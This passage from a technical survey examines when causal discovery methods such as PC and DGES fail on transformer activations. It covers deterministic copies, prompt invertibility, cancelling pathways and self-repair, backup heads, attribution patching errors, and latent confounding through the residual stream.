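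Controlling for a variable can make factors dependent on each other, just as it can make the two causes of a collider dependent. A history that takes this control into account must contain either all the factors in such a dependent group or none of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, under this definition, two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

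The coins that sometimes flip have three factors: the original coin, the first flip and the second flip.

| Controlling for | History of X | History of A | History of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | coin | coin, flip 1 | coin, flip 1, flip 2 |
| A | coin, flip 1 | none | flip 2 |
| X | none | flip 1 | flip 1, flip 2 |
| B | all three | all three | none |

Each of the last three rows controls for one variable, and the pair to compare is the other two. Their histories are disjoint only in the row for A, which gives the one correct independence. Exact copies have a single factor, the coin. Controlling for any copy leaves the other two with empty histories, so the model correctly entails all three independences.

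The model can't recover the order of copying. Garrabrant and colleagues say that one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. For the flipping coins, the first row of the table gives the order X, then A, then B. The original and its exact copies all have the same history, so nothing in the model distinguishes them.

### Discovery methods for deterministic relations

Li and colleagues replace independence tests with an exact search for the best-scoring graph among all possible graphs. The score rewards fit and penalises edges. With enough data, an empty graph cannot score best on the copied coins, because it would entail that the coins are independent. The method's guarantee depends on the *sparsest Markov representation* assumption, that the true graph and its equivalents have fewer edges than any other graph that satisfies the Markov condition.

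The copied coins produce a tie, because any of the three can go in the middle of a two-edge chain and all three chains satisfy the Markov condition. For the vector and its mean, the assumption can hold if each entry of the vector is a separate node. With three independent entries, the true graph has four edges, three into Y and one from Y to Z. A graph that connects Z directly to the entries instead needs six, so the search selects the true graph over that one. PC would delete the edge from Y to Z once it controlled for all three entries.

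Exact search is feasible only for small graphs, so Li and colleagues developed a faster, three-stage method called Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES).

1. Find every minimal deterministic cluster, meaning a smallest set of variables in which some member is a function of the others. The test is whether a regression leaves any residual variance. causal-learn's *DGES*, an implementation in a Python library, looks at the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix instead, where a zero indicates an exact linear relation.
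2. Run a greedy search that adds and removes one edge at a time, but ignore any independence that arises because the controlled variables determine one of the pair.
3. Run the exact search on the clusters and their neighbours only, to remove the redundant edges that stage 2 leaves behind.

The usual score takes the logarithm of the residual variance, which is undefined when the variance is zero, so Li and colleagues add a small constant to the variance.

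One test of DGES used five variables from the US census: age, sex, occupation, annual income, and the same income multiplied by a constant adjustment factor. PC deleted every edge between the two income variables and the other three. DGES kept three of these edges, linking income to occupation and adjusted income to sex and age. But the two incomes carry the same information, so the data cannot be evidence that age affects one and not the other.

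The theorem for DGES excludes such cases. It covers only edges that touch at least one variable outside the clusters, and it requires each outside variable to have fewer parents in a cluster than the cluster's size minus one. An outside variable can therefore have at most one parent among V₁, V₂ and V₃ if V₃ = V₁ + V₂, and no parents in a cluster that is a pair of copies. For a chain of variables that determine one another, like the copied coins, Li and colleagues say the method may return a graph with every possible edge.

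Yang and colleagues propose a method for linear systems in which every variable is a mixture of independent sources. It allows both deterministic relations and latent confounders. It requires an effect to contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks, a condition that an exact copy always fails. It also requires that the analyst can recover the mixture from the data, which is usually possible only if the sources are non-Gaussian. Other methods use the shape of a nonlinear function to decide which of two deterministically related variables is the cause, but in a transformer the order of computation already determines the direction.

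A complete record of a transformer's activations fails these conditions. Every activation belongs to a deterministic cluster, so the DGES theorem covers no edges. There is also only one source, the prompt. The methods could still apply to a small set of neurons or features, as long as none of them determine one another. But Li and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, which is harder to defend when most of the network is left out of the data.

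### When one hidden state determines the prompt

A copied coin is an extreme case, because each variable determines both its cause and its effect. A transformer's complete hidden states (the full residual stream vectors) are nearly as extreme. A state determines what comes after it, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the final state at the last token also determines the entire prompt.

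They prove that, for transformers that predict each token from the earlier ones, no two different prompts produce exactly the same final state, with probability one over the random starting weights. They also prove that training preserves this property.

1. Fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. If the network's nonlinear functions are smooth enough, as the common GELU function is, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
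2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is enough to find one choice of weights for which the two states differ, and such a choice always exists. For example, one attention head can copy the first token on which the prompts disagree.
3. Random starting weights from a continuous distribution therefore almost surely avoid any collision.
4. A step of gradient descent is also real-analytic, and it cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

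Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models and found none among about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last-token states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Their algorithm exactly reconstructed all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the states at every position in one layer. The last token's state alone contains enough information in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

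The result concerns sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not strictly invertible, because their linear maps, normalization and attention can all send different vectors to the same output. They become invertible only when the inputs are restricted. This restriction does not limit causal discovery, since the data come from prompts, which are token sequences.

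The final state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every activation. Controlling for the final state therefore makes everything else in the network constant, so all pairs of activations become independent. D-separation would never predict this from controlling for a late effect. For example, let X and Y be independent bits and let Z = X + 2Y, which takes a different value for each of the four combinations. Z determines both bits, so they remain independent when we control for Z, whereas d-separation predicts that they become dependent because Z is a collider.

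The earlier prompts "Mary waved and" and "John waved and" had the same state at "and" only because layer 1 moved no information between positions. A trained layer would normally move at least some information about the name to that position.

How much this affects a real analysis depends on the test. If every prompt has its own state, no two rows of the table match, and an analyst who controls for the state exactly has nothing to compare. Practical tests use regression instead, which introduces approximation error. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution, A = X² and B = A². X determines both A and B, so they are independent given X. But X is uncorrelated with either, so controlling for it linearly leaves the correlation between A and B at 0.87. A partial-correlation test would keep the edge A–B, which happens to be correct, but delete the real edge X–A. The opposite problem arises when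 there are fewer prompts than the state has dimensions, because a linear regression on the state would then normally fit any activation perfectly.

### Neurons, features and copies

A single neuron usually determines much less about the input. If Z = X + Y instead of X + 2Y, then when Z = 1 we know that the two bits differ but not which of them is 1. Controlling for Z then makes them dependent, as expected from d-separation. In exact arithmetic, the argument about analytic functions would probably apply to a single smooth neuron too. In practice, a neuron stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so some of 100,000 prompts must share one. SAE features usually determine even less, because each is zero on most inputs. If we know only that a feature for hunger is zero, we know little about the rest of the prompt.

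A neuron's value is again fully determined when the controlled variables include all of its inputs. Suppose a neuron depends on three recorded features and affects one later neuron. The three features fix the first neuron's value, so controlling for all of them makes it independent of the later neuron. PC chooses what to control for from a variable's current neighbours, and the three features are real neighbours of the first neuron. Unless PC has already deleted one of the edges between them and that neuron by mistake, it will run this test and wrongly delete the edge between the two neurons. Recording more of the network therefore makes this error more likely.

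Features that persist across layers are closer to the copied coins. If no block writes along a direction of the residual stream, the value along that direction stays the same from one layer to the next. Yin and colleagues' path for "-self", with one feature in each of layers 8 to 12, may contain such features. If two of them were exact copies, no data could show which one a later component depended on.

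Real features are more likely to be close copies than exact ones, since a separate SAE computes them at each layer and other blocks may write along similar directions. The table shows the effect of a small difference in a linear chain where X has variance 1, and A and B each add independent noise with variance 0.01 to the value before them.

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for the third |
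|---|---|---|
| X and A | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| X and B | 0.990 | 0 |

The correct pattern reappears, and would do so however small the noise was, because a partial correlation rescales whatever variation is left. But the result now depends entirely on the 1 per cent by which neighbouring copies differ. The graph will be right if these differences come from independent changes at each layer. If they come from the SAEs' errors, or from a third feature that leaks into several layers at once, the test will reflect those effects and give little information about how the model passes information along.

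### Dropping variables and adding noise

The simplest remedy is to drop variables that others determine. Yang and colleagues mention work from 1996 that recovers a reduced model this way. Dropping a variable does not create latent confounders as long as the variables that determine it stay in the data. If three features determine the activation of a neuron that affects ten later components, controlling for the features still separates those components from one another. However, the graph then has 30 edges from features to components instead of the 13 that ran through the neuron, and it no longer shows that the effect passes through a single neuron, which is often what an interpretability researcher wants to know. Keeping one of several near-copies is easier to justify if the question is which concepts affect which, and the layer doesn't matter. In a complete record, though, the prompt determines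 every other variable, so this remedy would leave only the prompt.

Factored space models avoid the mismatch between graph and data, but they add little for ordinary prompts. If the whole prompt is the only factor, every activation that varies has the same history. The models are more useful when a researcher generates prompts from several independent choices, as with the sentences about John and Mary. A neuron's history is then the set of choices that affect it, which shows what the neuron responds to but not which other neurons it takes input from. The theory also covers only finite, discrete variables, so activations would need rounding into categories. Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying the theory to neural networks but do not develop the idea.

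A third remedy is to add noise, as the flipping coins did, but the result depends on where the noise is added. Suppose a researcher runs the deterministic chain and then flips 10 per cent of the entries in each column of the saved table. The noise in the column for A never reaches B, so that column is only an imperfect record of the value that B copied. In the noisy table, when A is 1, B is 1 with probability 0.82, but that probability is 0.89 if X is also 1 and 0.50 if X is 0. X and B are therefore no longer independent given A, as they should be in this chain, and PC keeps all three edges.

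The noise therefore has to enter during the forward pass, so that later components receive it, and it has to be large enough. Suppose X is +1 or −1, A copies X, and B copies A, with each copy adding a random number between −0.1 and 0.1. A and B are now dependent given X, as they should be. But the sign of B still reveals X exactly, so X and A remain independent given B, and PC with a perfect independence test would delete a real edge. (A test based on partial correlation would keep the edge, because partial correlation can't make full use of the sign and would be about 0.7.) Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. Their algorithm still recovers the prompt if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that different next tokens would produce. Compressing the weights of several models to 4 bits also caused no collisions.

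Noise large enough to hide the prompt might also stop the model from working normally, and the graph would then describe the noisy model. Smaller noise changes the model less, but a test can detect it only if the regression's approximation error is even smaller.

Researchers can also use the noise more directly, because they know its exact value in every run and know that it is independent of the prompt. If the noise added to A correlates with B, then A affects B, and showing this requires neither the faithfulness condition nor a search for separating sets. Researchers can add separate noise to many components in one pass, so this could take fewer passes than testing each edge in turn. But adding noise is an experiment on the model, and the main reason to infer the graph from recorded activations was to avoid experiments.

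## Checking faithfulness when pathways cancel

A variable can also appear unrelated to something it affects because its effects along two routes cancel, as they did in Averin and colleagues' example. This could happen even if the network weren't deterministic and every activation had its own noise. Such cancellation is easy to construct in a transformer, because later components can read what an earlier component added to the residual stream and subtract some of it.

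### A worked cancellation

Suppose component a adds its signal directly to the output y. A later component b adds −c times the same signal, along with some unrelated content e:

$$b = -c\,a + e, \qquad y = a + b = (1-c)\,a + e$$

Let a and e be independent with variance 1. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation at the 5 per cent level.

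| c | Correlation of a and y | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 790 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 78,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

When c is close to 1, the number of prompts needed is about 7.85 × Var(e) / (1 − c)². Making 1 − c ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many prompts. The number also grows with the variance of e, which could be large in a real model, where many components write to the same position.

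At c = 1, the PC algorithm deletes the edge between a and y in its first round of tests. It keeps a–b and b–y, which have correlations of −0.71 and 0.71. Since it separated a from y without controlling for b, it labels b a collider and draws a → b ← y. In a transformer the output cannot affect an earlier component, so an analyst who knows the order of computation would notice the mistake. Forbidding backward arrows changes the graph to a → b → y, which is still wrong and implies that a and y are dependent, although the test found them independent.

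*How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that detects contradictions of this kind. It compares the algorithm's existing test results with the independences that its final graph entails, so it needs neither new tests nor the true graph. In one of the paper's examples, X affects Y directly and also through Z and W, and the two effects cancel. PC returns the chain X–Z–W–Y, which contradicts the test result that X and Y are independent. Computing the score on subsets of the data can help distinguish a violated assumption from a small-sample error. But a wrong graph can also agree with every test, as a → b ← y does, and the score then does not detect the error.

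The cancellation violates faithfulness only if b is one of the variables. If the data contain only a and y, the correct graph has no edge, because changing a also changes b and leaves y unchanged.

### The measure-zero argument and strong faithfulness

The usual measure-zero defence of the faithfulness condition applies to this example, since c would have to equal exactly 1. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, illustrate the general argument with three variables:

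$$X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

X₁ and X₃ are uncorrelated when a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃ = 0. If each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the possible triples fill a cube, and the triples that satisfy this equation form a curved surface inside it. A surface has no volume, so a random point in the cube almost never lands on it. The same holds for the other two cancellations in this graph. One makes X₂ and X₃ uncorrelated, and the other makes X₁ and X₂ independent given X₃.

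This defence assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, a test can't distinguish a tiny correlation from zero, so researchers need a stronger assumption called *λ-strong faithfulness*. It requires every correlation and partial correlation to exceed a threshold λ in absolute value, unless d-separation makes it zero. For PC on a fixed number of variables, the threshold shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The assumption excludes parameter values near the surfaces as well as on them, and this larger region has nonzero volume.

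Uhler and colleagues measured the volume by simulation, drawing 10,000 random graphs for each setting with coefficients uniform between −1 and 1. For graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, strong faithfulness failed in nearly all cases at λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent at λ = 0.01 and about 70 per cent at λ = 0.001. A threshold of 0.001 corresponds to about a million samples.

Some of these failures involve no cancellation. In a tree there is only one route between any two variables, so a small correlation can only come from weak links. Uhler and colleagues derive lower bounds on the share of coefficient choices that fail, and the bounds are higher for graphs with more routes. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bound is 9 per cent for a tree, 37 per cent for a single ring, and over 99.9 per cent for a graph in which two of the variables are each connected to all eight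 others. Requiring every coefficient to be large removes most failures in trees but makes hardly any difference in that last graph, where many parallel routes can cancel even if each link is strong. A transformer's wiring has far more parallel routes than that graph.

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, found the same pattern for nonlinear relations. Among sparse graphs of six variables, only about half the distributions met the condition at λ = 0.03, and about 20 per cent did at λ = 0.1. To test how much this matters for recovering graphs, they generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs, using small neural networks as the causal functions, and scored every possible graph with networks of the same type. This ruled out two common causes of failure, an incomplete search and a poorly chosen model. The method still recovered only 34 of the 90 graphs from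 2,500 samples and 35 from 8,000. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated λ below 0.05. Like the simulations of linear systems, these results do not show how often the cause was cancellation and how often it was simply a weak relation.

Uhler and colleagues point out that if an analyst knows the order of the variables, the problem reduces to testing each possible edge once, while controlling for all other variables that come before the effect. In the worked example, this means testing a against y while controlling for b. Since y = a + b, the partial correlation is exactly 1, whatever the value of c.

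In a transformer the order is known, but this solution also requires b to be in the data and a to still vary once the controlled variables are fixed. In a full record of the network, a would be fixed too, because the controlled variables would include its own inputs.

None of these percentages estimates how often cancellation occurs in a language model, because they depend on how the coefficients are drawn. *Hypersurfaces and their singularities in partial correlation testing* (2012) treats the volume that satisfies strong faithfulness as the prior probability that PC can recover the true graph, which makes sense only if real coefficients follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. Training adjusts weights to improve predictions rather than drawing them at random, so it could favour cancellation where it helps or remove it where it wastes capacity. The measure-zero argument also depends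 on how the coefficients are drawn, so finding out how often cancellation occurs requires examining trained models.

### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found evidence of opposing components in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *total effect* is the change in the output when they ablate the layer and let everything downstream recompute. The *direct effect* is the change when they ablate the layer but hold every other component at its original value. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also damage later layers that rely on the ablated one.

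They explain how this can happen with a toy model in which x copies an input u and a second component f adds to it, so y = x + f. Two choices of f make the total effect of x zero:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

| | Output in the intact model | Correlation of x and y | Output after setting x to 0 |
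|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | none, since y is constant | 0 |
| Self-repair | u | 1 | u |

Erasure is the worked example with c = 1 and no other content. Neither observation nor an ordinary ablation can detect x's effect on y, because f changes along with x. In self-repair, only ablation misses the effect. The recorded data still show a perfect correlation between x and y, so an observational method would correctly find that edge. It would miss f, however, because f equals zero on every prompt. This makes f independent of both its causes and its effects, which also violates the faithfulness condition.

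The real model did some of both. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, lowered it less after the ablation. The attention response mattered more for ablations in earlier layers, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs. The model behaved this way even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and had earlier been proposed as the cause.

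Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If all of that were erasure, it would correspond to c = 0.7 in the worked example, where a test still works but needs 93 prompts instead of 13. However, the 70 per cent figure is an average for whole layers, so cancellation could be stronger in individual components.

### Copy suppression

One well-studied attention head shows why training might produce opposing pathways. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the prompt, the head lowers that token's score. In the sentence about John buying flowers, for example, earlier heads raise the score of "Mary", and a copy-suppressing head would attend to "Mary" in the prompt and lower the score again. The paper traces this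 behaviour to the head's weights and explains 76.9 per cent of the head's impact.

The head improves the model's calibration, or how well its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, because earlier layers tend to copy too confidently. This can lead training to create a negative dependence on an earlier component, but it wouldn't push c to exactly 1, since correcting overconfidence requires removing only part of the signal.

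Copy suppression also produces self-repair without any component that acts as a replacement. If a researcher ablates the head that was raising the score for "Mary", the suppressing head has nothing left to suppress and stops lowering that score, so the output changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar behaviour in single neurons. They ablated an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked for the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most for the loss. In the intact model, that neuron typically had a negative direct effect, which weakened after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole almost always had a positive direct effect, so a causal graph with one node for the whole layer would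 not have shown the neuron's opposing effect.

### The dose study

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent self-repair is a release of opposition that was already present. A single ablation can't test this because it shows a component's behaviour only before and after, so they varied the strength of the intervention.

Their task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They used pairs of statements that differ only in one attribute, and tested 7- to 9-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") accounted for a little over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. If the core neuron has the value a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, the experimenters set it to

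$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

Here λ is the dose and is unrelated to the λ of strong faithfulness. At λ = 1 the core keeps its normal value, at 0 it has the midpoint of the pair, and at −1 it has the partner's value. Standard ablations also set a dose, but nobody chooses its size. For example, if a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value on the false statement.

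With the core held at a given dose, the experimenters replaced the activation of one downstream unit with its value on the partner statement, under the corresponding dose. The resulting loss of verdict margin is the unit's contribution E. A negative E means that the unit works against the correct verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

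The slope γ measures how the unit responds to the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and a unit with a positive slope is a *relay*. For example, one neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model contributed −2.87 on average in the intact model, where the full verdict margin averaged 9.4. When the core took its partner's value, the neuron's average contribution rose to −0.51. A line through those two points has γ = −1.18 and an intercept of −1.69. The neuron seemed to compensate for the change, but it opposed the verdict at both doses, just less strongly after the change.

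Of the 81 downstream units the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. A component that switches on only when the core fails would instead have given a flat stretch followed by a rise. Ahmad and colleagues also compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions from which each unit reads. Units better aligned with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This supports the idea that the coupling is a fixed property of the weights, although alignment predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

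The count of 52 counterweights doesn't show how common they are in general, because the experimenters chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and studied only one task at one token position. The four featured counterweights, one per model, reduced the intact verdict by 1 to 30 per cent of the full margin. None came close to cancelling it alone, but several together could.

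The straight line alone does not rule out a backup component either. A unit with an intercept of 1 and a slope of −1 contributes nothing at λ = 1, 1 at λ = 0, and 2 at λ = −1. Like a backup, it would be inactive in the intact model and take over as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues would still call it a counterweight, because the core suppresses it. So the evidence that a unit already opposes the verdict in the intact model is its measured contribution at λ = 1, which is clearly negative for the Qwen neuron but close to zero for many of the Llama units.

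### Backup components and co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from the opposite view that ablation can activate a dormant backup. Their main case is GPT-2 Small's choice of name in sentences like the one about John buying flowers. Three heads normally write the correct name to the output. Ablating them reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight previously documented backup heads compensate. The backups' combined direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

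Measurements of individual components in the intact model can provably fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. The CoAx method instead measures the effect of ablating each candidate with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, CoAx scored 0.941 at identifying the documented backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

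Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the score to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. The second control removed the main heads while holding CoAx's top eight candidates at their original outputs, so that the candidates could not compensate. This caused a further drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead.

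The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, components that CoAx ranked higher tended to carry more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, extending a circuit with the heads that CoAx selected worked better than extending it with random heads. The selected heads also did better than other heads of the same type, a harder comparison, in five of the eight models.

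These findings are compatible with much of the dose study. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task and found that seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the straight-line law, all with negative slopes. A negative slope means that a head contributes more as the main signal weakens, which is what Gong and colleagues observed in the backups. The backups' response also grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. They already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they weren't fully dormant. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to describe such a head as a spare that takes over or as one that the main heads normally hold back.

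For causal discovery, it matters more whether the component varies in the intact model. A counterweight that responds to ordinary changes in an earlier component is negatively correlated with it, and a test can detect this even if the earlier component's correlation with the output has disappeared. A perfectly dormant backup doesn't vary, so it has no correlations to detect, and more prompts of the same kind will not reveal it.

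### Cancellation in attribution patching

Cancellation also causes problems for the gradient methods that estimate the effects of many interventions at once. One of them, *attribution patching*, multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to the component's activation.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching (AtP) can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. A 10 per cent error would hardly matter if the component had only one of these effects, but here it can remove the component from a list of candidates.

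The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that estimates of opposite sign don't cancel. When GradDrop blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate for this component returns to 10.

The paper tested whether cancellation was the cause in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain. It divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Among neurons with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Three neurons that the original method had badly underrated had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. If the total effect had the same sign as the direct effect, the first two ratios correspond to values of c of about 0.81 and 0.92 in the worked example. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.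 These were among the worst cases for a single pair of prompts, but they show that an individual neuron's effects can nearly cancel in a real model.

The problem was less serious when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation depended on the particular pair. But they averaged the absolute sizes of the effects, whereas a correlation averages effects with their signs. Suppose c is 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Then a raises the output by half a unit per unit of signal on some prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the others, so its correlation with the output is zero. The two are still dependent, because the output varies more when a is large in either direction. A test for general dependence could detect this, but a test based on correlation would delete the edge.

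*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposed scoring the reliability of each estimate and applying a second-order correction, which takes more compute, only to the doubtful ones. A better approximation gets closer to the total effect, but the total effect is itself small when pathways cancel. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching, which they use as ground truth, underestimates the importance of a component if later ones compensate for its removal.

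### Measurements that reveal a cancelled path

To reveal the path, an experimenter has to stop the second component from responding. The table compares four measurements for the worked example with c = 0.9 and for the toy model of self-repair. The last three rows give the size of the output change per unit of the main component's signal.

| Measurement | Counterweight, c = 0.9 | Perfect backup |
|---|---|---|
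| Correlation of the main component with the output | 0.10 | 1 |
| Effect of ablating the main component | 0.1 | 0 |
| The same, with the other component frozen at its original value | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the other component already ablated | 1 | 1 |

The direct effect is the easiest of these to obtain. It is the effect a component has when every other component is frozen. For effects on the logits, a researcher can calculate it without an experiment by multiplying the component's recorded output by the final matrix, using the normalization factor from the original run. A component with a large direct effect and a small total effect is a good candidate for a cancelled path or a backup. But this works only for components that write to the final token position. A head that acts earlier in the prompt, or only through other heads, has a direct effect of zero however important it is.

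Freezing a single opposing component avoids that restriction, since it leaves the other indirect routes open. It also identifies which component was responsible, as freezing heads did in GPT-2 Small. But the researcher has to know which component to freeze, and can't learn this from a weak correlation between the first component and the output.

Joint ablation can find the second component by search. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so testing every pair would take 10,296 ablations per prompt, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. CoAx needs only two ablations per candidate, but the researcher must already know the main heads. If a counterweight masks the effect of one of those heads so that neither correlation nor ordinary ablation detects it, the researcher may not know to include it.

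## Checking sufficiency: confounding through the residual stream

A missing common cause creates an edge between components that don't affect each other, whereas cancelling pathways can hide a real edge. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no common cause is missing. In a transformer, however, any two components that read the residual stream can share a source, and few studies record everything that writes to it.

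### Two readers of one source

Suppose an early component writes a signal u to the residual stream. A component in layer 5 and another in layer 8 both read it, along with content that only one of them reads:

$$H_1 = u + e_1, \qquad H_2 = u + e_2$$

Suppose H₁ = u + e₁ and H₂ = u + e₂, where u, e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1. Then H₁ and H₂ each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. About 30 prompts give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the data include u, controlling for u reduces the correlation to zero and the PC algorithm deletes the edge between H₁ and H₂. If the data omit u, no measured variable removes the correlation, so the algorithm keeps the edge. Layer order rules out an effect of H₂ on H₁, so the analyst draws H₁ → H₂. A regression of H₂ on H₁ then gives the edge a weight of 1/2, even though overwriting H₁ would leave H₂ unchanged.

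Faltenbacher and colleagues use a confounded pair like this one as their example of a mismatch between the true graph and the kind of graph an algorithm can return. PC joins the two variables with an undirected edge, which agrees with the only test it ran. Nothing in the output therefore shows the mistake, and their coherency score does not detect it.

Methods that fit a regression usually add a penalty on the size of the weights, known as the Lasso, to keep the graph sparse. To see what the penalty does, add a third early component W, independent of the others and with variance 2, that has a small real effect on H₂, so that H₂ = u + 0.2W + e₂. The regression chooses weights a for H₁ and b for W that minimise

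$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(H_2 - aH_1 - bW)^2\right] + \tau\,(|a| + |b|)$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a = (1 − τ)/2 and b = (0.4 − τ)/2, until each reaches zero.

| Penalty τ | False edge, H₁ → H₂ | Real edge, W → H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty deletes the real edge long before the false one because it depends on how strongly two variables vary together, not on why they do.

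### What the data leave out

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 234 attention heads and MLPs and 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). A set of SAEs with one for each layer adds 425,984 features. A study that uses one kind of unit leaves out the others, and many studies then select among the units they have. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, builds a graph of SAE features but drops any with an activation density above 1 per cent, because such features are generic and hard to interpret. Features that are active in many unrelated contexts are also plausible common causes of the rest, so dropping them can turn useful controls into latent confounders. (The paper then tests groups of features by ablation, which does not rely on sufficiency.)

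*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) learns a directed graph over SAE features with DAGMA, which assumes no latent confounders. The graph's "causal fidelity score" averaged 5.65, against 2.48 for a method that used the features without a graph. But a graph could score well on average even if some of its edges joined features that share a cause and don't affect each other.

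Recording only the last token position can also leave out a common cause. If two heads in different layers both copy information to that position from a name's position, the state at the name's position corresponds to u.

Layer normalization creates a less obvious common cause. It divides the whole vector at a position by a single number before a block reads it, so all the heads in a layer share that divisor at each position. Blocks in nearby layers have similar divisors because their input vectors are similar. Suppose two components would otherwise be independent with variance 1, but the shared divisor halves both on half the prompts. They remain uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.12 because both components tend to be small on the same prompts. A partial-correlation test would miss this dependence, but a more general test could detect it and lead the discovery algorithm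 to draw an edge between the components.

The prompt affects every component, so its topic, wording or length can make otherwise unrelated components correlated. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both.

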